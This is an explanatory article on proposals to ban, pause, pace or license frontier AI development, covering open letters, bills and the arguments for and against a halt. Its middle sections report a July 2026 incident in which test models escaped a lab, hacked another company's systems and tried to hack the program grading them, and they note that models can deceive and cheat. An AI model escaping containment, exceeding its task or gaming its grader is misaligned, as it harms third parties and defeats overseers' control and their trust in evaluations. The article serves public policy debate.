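# Should governments ban large language model research and deployment? Bans, pauses and the alternatives

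## What a ban, a pause and self-regulation mean, and who has called for them

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The requests range from a six-month halt on new training to a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some governments, companies and researchers prefer narrower rules, voluntary commitments or no new restrictions. As of December 2026, no government has banned superintelligence, though legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have introduced bills to ban it.

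Strictly, a ban is a legal prohibition with no end date, though newspapers use the word for almost any proposal to stop AI development. A moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met, and companies can enter one voluntarily. Pacing means slowing frontier development, by rule or agreement, without stopping it. Licensing makes an activity illegal unless a regulator has approved it. Self-regulation means that companies, institutions or professions set and enforce their own rules without legal compulsion.

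### What the rules would apply to

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer has it predict each next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. The developer then trains it further, on examples and on feedback about its answers, so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks.

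Deployment means making a model available for use, either publicly, through an app or a paid service, or internally, when the company's own staff use it for programming and research. Existing models could stay in use under a rule against training new ones. If a rule covered only public release, a company could still train a stronger model and use it internally, where it may help to build the next one.

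Only a few companies train frontier models, mainly because of the cost. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, and for years developers have made models more capable largely by using more of it. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, as well as electricity and engineers to keep them working. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, described the firms able to do this as "a very small pool of actors" in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, credited Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with most of the American frontier models; Google DeepMind also belongs on that list. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and once a developer publishes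 the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A limit on deployment could therefore affect thousands of businesses, whereas a limit on frontier training would directly bind only a handful of firms.

### Five choices in any ban

Anyone drafting a ban has to decide what it forbids, how long it lasts, what ends it, who enacts it and who enforces it. Two proposals with the same name can differ on all of these.

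The widest prohibition would cover research itself, down to small experiments in university departments. None of the open letters and statements that shaped the debate asks for that. A narrower rule forbids training above a certain size. Legislators can express it as a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The Future of Life Institute suggested this in 2023 in response to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. An inspector can apply a threshold before training starts, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But thresholds become outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. A rule against deployment can instead be based on tests of the finished model, but by then someone may steal the model, leak it or use it inside the company.

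The narrowest proposals forbid only superintelligence, so their scope depends on how they define it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 has a much lower threshold. According to their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it prohibits systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model as good as a competent professional in many fields could therefore fall under the bill without coming close to the statement's definition.

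How long a pause lasts depends on whether it ends on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date is easy to check, but it can arrive before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the pause. A condition ties the pause to that problem, but it leads to arguments over who decides whether it has been met, and a condition that nobody can meet makes the pause permanent. The Sanders and Casar bill includes both a ban and a pause. It would make superintelligence permanently illegal and separately halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has its rules and review process in place.

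A ban or mandatory pause could come from a legislature, a referendum, a regulator with existing powers, or a treaty between states. A national law reaches only the developers within that country's jurisdiction, while a treaty can reach further if rival states join it. Who enforces the rule is a separate decision. The Sanders and Casar bill would give the job to a new Cabinet-level department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A treaty would need inspectors whom every party accepts. In a voluntary pause, the companies monitor themselves unless they let outsiders in.

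### The calls of 2023

The first widely noticed call for a halt came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also proposed longer-term work for policymakers, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm from AI. The institute conceded in its FAQs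 that this work would take more than six months, but hoped the pause would create the political will to begin.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The early list was unreliable because the text had circulated on social media before its release and people had maliciously added others' names, which the institute then had to remove.

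Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, thought the letter distracted from the damage existing systems were already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, declined to sign because he wanted an indefinite halt.

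No company paused, and no government acted on the letter's fallback demand. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk, one of the letter's most famous signatories, went on to found xAI, a frontier developer. The letter did bring the idea of a halt into ordinary politics, and campaigners drew a lesson from it about competitive pressure. The institute had argued that companies might privately welcome a joint pause, but none would go first.

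On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Gates and professors from Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or in person, and so avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

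The sentence contains no request that a company or a government could carry out or refuse, which largely explains who signed it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Sceptics suspected that it was public relations, or an attempt by large firms to shape regulation in their favour. Its lasting use has been as evidence for advocates of a ban, who can point out that the people building frontier AI have signed a statement that it might end humanity, although agreeing on a danger does not commit anyone to a particular remedy.

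### From a pause to a prohibition

Protest groups formed around the same time. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and soon afterwards led a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That November, members protested at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They also protested in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. PauseAI wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems, overseen by an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could resume training if they could guarantee safety. Meindertsma has pressed for binding treaties and cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that such treaties can work.

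On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement, this time calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) presented this as a call for a ban. Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In the ordinary sense of the word, it is a moratorium, though one that ends when conditions are met rather than on a set date. The statement does not specify which scientists count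 towards a consensus or whether a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum would show public buy-in, so it is unclear how long the prohibition would last. It also names no body to enact or enforce the prohibition.

The 2025 statement stood out for the political range of its signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

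The demand then spread to other organisations. PauseAI and ControlAI, which both campaign against superintelligence, back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the 2025 prohibition with one small change. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely", whereas the original wording was "will be done". This is easier to meet, because showing that a safe method exists is easier than showing that every developer will use it.

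In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills to outlaw superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot".

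### The employees' letter of July 2026

One such warning had come in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

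*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction made the letter possible, because people could sign without believing that the time to intervene had come. The signatories' personal comments support his view. One OpenAI researcher foresaw an urgent need for an international slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

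The number of signatories rose from 1,134 at launch to 1,224 within about a day. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior safety staff at Google. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff totals from LinkedIn, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. Almost nobody signed from xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Only a small fraction of employees signed, but they included a large share of the senior research leadership. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, found the wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about the safety of a bridge as AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, the bridge would be closed at once.

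OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI would match him, and Musk also agreed. Two days later President Trump dismissed the idea. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that "we can put guardrails" while blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never materialise.

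Heads of state jointly called that month for control of frontier models. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, demands immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The White House chose an accord with the industry, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product, and that he opposed any system of government approval.

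### Positions in late 2026

Some advocates hold more than one of the positions below. Sanders wants both a pause and a ban, and the Future of Life Institute has endorsed the declaration's call for review before development, which amounts to licensing for highly autonomous systems.

| Position | What it would mean | One holder |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence, with no end date | Senator Bernie Sanders |
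| Conditional pause | No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Future of Life Institute |
| Pacing | Frontier companies slow down together, with outside evaluators to check them | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| Licensing | Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development, by a body that can prohibit them | American Federation of Teachers, as an endorser of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
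| Self-regulation | Companies make voluntary commitments in cooperation with government | The White House, through its September accord |
| No new restraint | Product liability disciplines developers, with no approval regime | David Sacks |

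## The arguments for and against stopping frontier AI

Advocates and opponents of a halt often start from the same fear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that powerful AI might, in the worst case, destroy all life on earth. The Labour peer Lord Hunt quotes that passage as a reason to stop in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, but Amodei thinks stopping would be a mistake. They disagree about whether developers can make the danger small while they keep building, and about what the world would lose by waiting.

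### Harm that nobody could undo

The precautionary argument is that frontier AI could do irreversible harm, such as killing everyone or permanently escaping human control, and that its developers cannot yet reliably control what they build. Many safety rules for aircraft and medicines grew out of accidents. Nobody could learn from an irreversible AI accident, so advocates conclude that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it.

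Much of the evidence about control comes from the developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the July break-in by OpenAI's test models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

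The July incident is good evidence that developers lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence of irreversible harm, because people could recover even from the botnet Amodei fears. Advocates rely on forecasts as evidence for the worst case. Hunt cites a December 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

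A common objection is that waiting also does irreversible harm, because people who die of a disease this year will not benefit from a cure found next year. A rule against all irreversible risks would therefore forbid both building AI and waiting. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range of a human mind, opposed the 2023 pause letter on similar grounds. His *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023) appeals to the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", under which anyone who proposes a restriction must account for the harm it would do, including the benefits people would forgo, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

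Defenders of precaution reply that extinction would be a loss on a different scale. When a patient dies, other people survive and can keep looking for the cure, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. On this view, even a small chance of extinction can justify a large sacrifice. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If people face that risk within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national income a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. The value of a halt likewise depends on whether it lowers the risk.

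### AI that speeds up AI research

Another argument for stopping is that AI may come to develop too quickly for governments to keep up. Laws, safety research and public debate move at a human pace, but AI systems now help to build their successors, so each generation may arrive sooner than the last. If that continues, governments will have less time to react the longer they wait, so on this view they should act while they still can.

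If safety researchers need a year to understand a new generation of models, they can just keep up when one arrives every year. If AI assistance cuts the interval to four months, three more will arrive in the time they take to understand the first. Amodei says a drastic acceleration began around the summer of 2026, and he attributes it mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared what is coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". It also reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of the July breach, and that Sam Altman afterwards said society might need time to harden itself against new capabilities.

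Sceptics doubt that the acceleration will go this far. Critics were unconvinced when Anthropic warned in June that AI might soon design and build its own successors, Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The companies that describe the acceleration also profit from a reputation for powerful technology. Faster programming does not produce more chips or electricity, and large experiments take time even if AI designs them. AI can also speed up safety research, and if it does so as much as it speeds up AI development, the researchers in the example will keep up.

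The argument can hold despite most of these objections, because it does not depend on an unlimited explosion. It requires only that capabilities improve faster than people's ability to check them, for long enough to matter. But it supports slowing down at least as well as it supports stopping, and Amodei uses it to argue for slowing down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

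### The case for a product recall

Hilary Sutcliffe, an adviser to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, thought the 2023 letter had asked for the wrong thing. *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023) starts from the consumer-law principle that companies should not sell a product they cannot make safe. Sutcliffe argues that chatbot makers do not know how their software works, what harm it might cause or how to prevent that harm, so they should withdraw it until they can prove to regulators and the public that it is safe.

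She compares this with two recalls in the car industry. Toyota recalled 8.1 million cars because the accelerator could catch in the floor mat, which cost it $3.2 billion, and Volkswagen recalled 11 million for cheating on emissions tests. She considers recalling chatbots easy by comparison, since three companies would only have to take down software that was not yet making them money. A coalition of citizens, academics, politicians, regulators and companies would agree on what was acceptable and how to achieve it before the products returned.

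Sutcliffe's argument doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, because her complaint is about products already on sale. For the same reason, a recall would affect deployment but not training.

The comparison with cars is weakest on repair, because Toyota's engineers could find and fix the fault, while a chatbot's tendency to invent facts has no single faulty part. A recall that lasted until the fault was gone might never end. Goertzel, writing on the same day as Sutcliffe, regarded invented facts as a problem only for users who forget that they are using an early-stage tool, and noted that general-purpose 3D printers stay on sale although some can print guns. A recall would also no longer be cheap. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already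 on thousands of private computers.

A more limited recall avoids most of these difficulties. One of Sutcliffe's examples was a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat that produced sexually inappropriate replies. A regulator could order the company to withdraw the chatbot until it fixed the fault, much as regulators do with cars. This would protect some users, but frontier development would continue.

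### AI that might suffer

The arguments so far concern harm to people. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a moratorium on behalf of the machines. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be enormous and irrevocable.
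2. Conscious machines might suffer, and they might one day far outnumber human beings.
3. Science has no good theory of consciousness, and no account of suffering that would apply to computers as well as to brains, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. Running an incalculable risk of this size is unethical, so the research should stop until people understand more.

Metzinger defines suffering as any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had the choice. He also assumes that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who weighed the two equally might accept the risk of suffering in order to create a great many happy machines.

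The moratorium would come with a duty to fund research into artificial suffering, and the ban could end before 2050 or continue beyond it, depending on the findings. Metzinger identifies four conditions that a system must meet to suffer, including conscious experience and a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. If engineers could reliably block any one of the four, they would prevent the suffering. He admits that the research might produce the first machine that suffers.

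It may be hard to build a capable conscious machine that feels no pain. Pain steers animals away from damage, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that a machine could have that benefit without suffering. Metzinger also foresees that companies would be tempted to build in suffering if it made a system learn faster and the system could not switch it off.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, which means applying an idea to the wrong kind of thing. Some theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. If they are right, no computer will ever suffer, whatever text it produces about itself. But Metzinger's argument requires only that nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, and a disputed theory does not settle that question.

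Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, think that current systems are probably not conscious but that later ones could be. They compare four futures, according to whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. In the worst, AI is conscious but people believe it is not, and the resulting suffering might exceed that of animals in farming and research. In the next worst, AI is not conscious but people believe it is, and they harm humans and animals by giving weight to the supposed interests of machines that feel nothing. They recommend that nobody try to build conscious AI and that researchers work on ways to detect it.

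Whether such a rule would affect large language models depends heavily on its wording. A ban on intentionally building conscious AI would not apply to frontier companies that were only trying to build useful tools. Metzinger's ban also covers research that "knowingly risks" consciousness, so it could apply to any developer that considers consciousness in its models a real possibility. A developer that never looked into the question might escape the ban, so a law with that wording would also need to require developers to investigate.

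### Deaths that AI might prevent

Opponents of a halt also argue on moral grounds that any delay would mean more deaths, because disease and ageing kill people every day and advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make human extinction an academic subject, develops this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 62 million a year. He compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will soon die anyway.

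His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

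(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also calculates how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk, since the real choice is seldom between launching now and never launching. In most cases he finds that the best wait is less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because fast research soon lowers the risk, while very slow research lowers it too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The exception is when the risk is very high and research achieves almost nothing, in which case it is best never to launch.

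In a more detailed version of Bostrom's analysis, safety research advances fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. So Bostrom's work supports a pause, but a later and shorter one than most campaigners want.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, a loss that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized. Häggström adds that few people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone's death in exchange for living to 1,000, and that such a gamble would need the consent of most of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people, and says that his results do not by themselves imply any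 particular policy. They do show that old and sick people have more to lose from a delay than young and healthy people, which campaigners for a pause seldom mention.

The number of lives lost to a halt also depends on what it forbids. Hunt wants a moratorium on superintelligence that lets beneficial applications flourish. Under such a rule, laboratories could keep using narrower AI to design drugs, and the lives lost would be the additional ones that superintelligence could have saved. Some of the delay in medicine would occur anyway because, as Bostrom notes, many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world.

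### Amodei's reasons for staying at the front

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a further reason not to stop, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so if the careful ones stopped, careless or authoritarian ones could take the lead. He concludes that careful developers should stay at the front and slow down enough to be safe.

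Amodei also claims that a careful leader prompts its rivals to improve, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

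Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks superintelligence may be different. He also thinks that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices fall far short. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

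Amodei also has a conflict of interest. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that the head of the company winning the race should not decide how fast it goes. Amodei answers that government should be able to block dangerous training and releases. But his promise to stop depends on Anthropic's own judgement, and a company that has staked its future on building AI safely has strong incentives to conclude that it can.

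Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement because the American lead over China is far shorter. He also tested one of Amodei's proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. In his group's model, such a rule starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are well short of the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

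Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. So he and Amodei both reject an American halt that would continue regardless of what China does. They disagree about whether to pause before negotiating or keep building during the talks, and about how much a short lead can achieve. Anthropic has warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as Olson and Schechner reported in June.

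### Speculation and distraction

Many opponents of a ban think the danger is too speculative to justify one. They argue that governments should forbid a technology only when they have clear evidence of serious harm, and that predictions of extinction rest on opinion. Goertzel accepts bans on things like bioweapons, whose danger is plain, but not on a technology just because it "might eventually serve as the seed of something dangerous".

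In 2023 he argued that large language models could not sustain long chains of original reasoning, and that they posed no real threat unless they could do this and act to some degree on their own. The July incident is hard to reconcile with this part of his case. His demand for evidence does not depend on it, but nobody can observe an extinction before it happens.

Without observations, estimates of the risk rely on expert judgement. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. People who work full-time on catastrophic risk commonly give figures around 25%. They know the arguments best, but many of them chose the work because they already found the arguments convincing.

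O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because people can worry most about something likely and moderately bad while still thinking that something much worse has a 5% chance. The result is good evidence of researchers' priorities but little evidence of the probabilities they would give.

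Supporters of a halt reply that uncertainty is no reason to treat a risk as zero. Jones finds that, under most of the assumptions he tries, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. Households insure against fires that will probably never happen, but insurance has a known and modest cost, and a ban could cost much more.

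Critics also argue that the campaign for a ban does harm because politicians and journalists can deal with only so much at once, and talk of extinction takes their attention from problems that exist now. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that such talk draws discussion, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan and colleagues also want more attention for present harms.

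If attention does work like this, the complaint is a reason for campaigners to change what they talk about, but it has no bearing on whether frontier AI is dangerous. The causes may also help each other. Teachers' and actors' unions already back a prohibition on superintelligence, and outside testing can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. The complaint is strongest when governments have to choose, for example when a regulator with a small staff must decide which models to test and what to test them for.

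### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the numbers people put in. Suppose that a one-year delay costs *L* lives because medical progress comes later, that a catastrophe would kill *N* people, and that the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by *r*. On average the delay saves *r* × *N* lives and costs *L*, so it breaks even when

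*r* = *L* / *N*.

If *N* is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, and the delay results in 1 million deaths, *r* is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. If AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, *r* is 0.75 percentage points, or one chance in 133. The larger figure is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that AI would end every kind of death and that delaying AI by a year would delay every cure by a full year. The smaller figure represents a case in which AI helps medicine a good deal but leaves most causes of death in place.

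| Effect of the delay on the chance of catastrophe | Result if the delay costs 1 million lives | Result if the delay costs 60 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percentage point | 79 million saved | 20 million saved |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 7 million saved | 52 million lost |
| Stays the same | 1 million lost | 60 million lost |
| Rises by 0.1 points | 9 million lost | 68 million lost |
| Rises by 1 point | 81 million lost | 140 million lost |

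If the delay raises the risk, *r* is negative and waiting loses lives twice over, through later cures and through a likelier catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out one way this could happen. In its model, some of the danger comes from each advance in capability and some from the systems that already exist. A pause stops the advances, but people remain exposed to the existing systems. Call that exposure *w* per month, and let *m* be the monthly rate at which safety knowledge grows during the pause. A pause of *δ* months then changes the total hazard *H* by

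Δ*H* = −*v* × (1 − e^(−*mδ*)) / *m*,

where *v* is the net saving per month, meaning the protection that new knowledge gives later minus the exposure in the meantime. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so it falls only if *v* is positive. If safety research makes no progress, *m* is zero and the pause simply adds *δ* × *w*. With an invented exposure of 0.0001 a month, a fruitless year would add about 0.12 percentage points to the risk, or nearly 10 million expected deaths.

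Longer pauses also bring diminishing returns in this model. The fraction in the formula converts calendar months into effective ones. If *m* were 0.05, a 12-month pause would count as 9 effective months and a 24-month pause as 14. The model assumes that the developer then resumes exactly the path it would have followed without the pause. Bostrom lists ways a real pause might go worse. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or computing power could build up and allow a sudden jump when the pause ended. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also make people unwilling to accept a later one.

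People who agree on all the harms of a delay can still disagree about whether it is justified, because they start from different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose a one-year delay causes 60 million deaths, and so must lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. For someone who puts that risk at 25%, the delay must remove only 3% of it. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, it must remove 15%. For someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, the delay can't be worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only half a point. But if the delay causes 1 million deaths, that person should accept it if it removes at least 2.5% of the risk.

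The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. With 800 million deaths instead of 8 billion, each break-even figure is ten times higher, or 0.125 and 7.5 points. Counting future generations lowers the figures. If extinction also prevented 792 billion future lives, and each counted as much as a life today, the higher of the original break-even figures would fall from 0.75 points to 0.0075.

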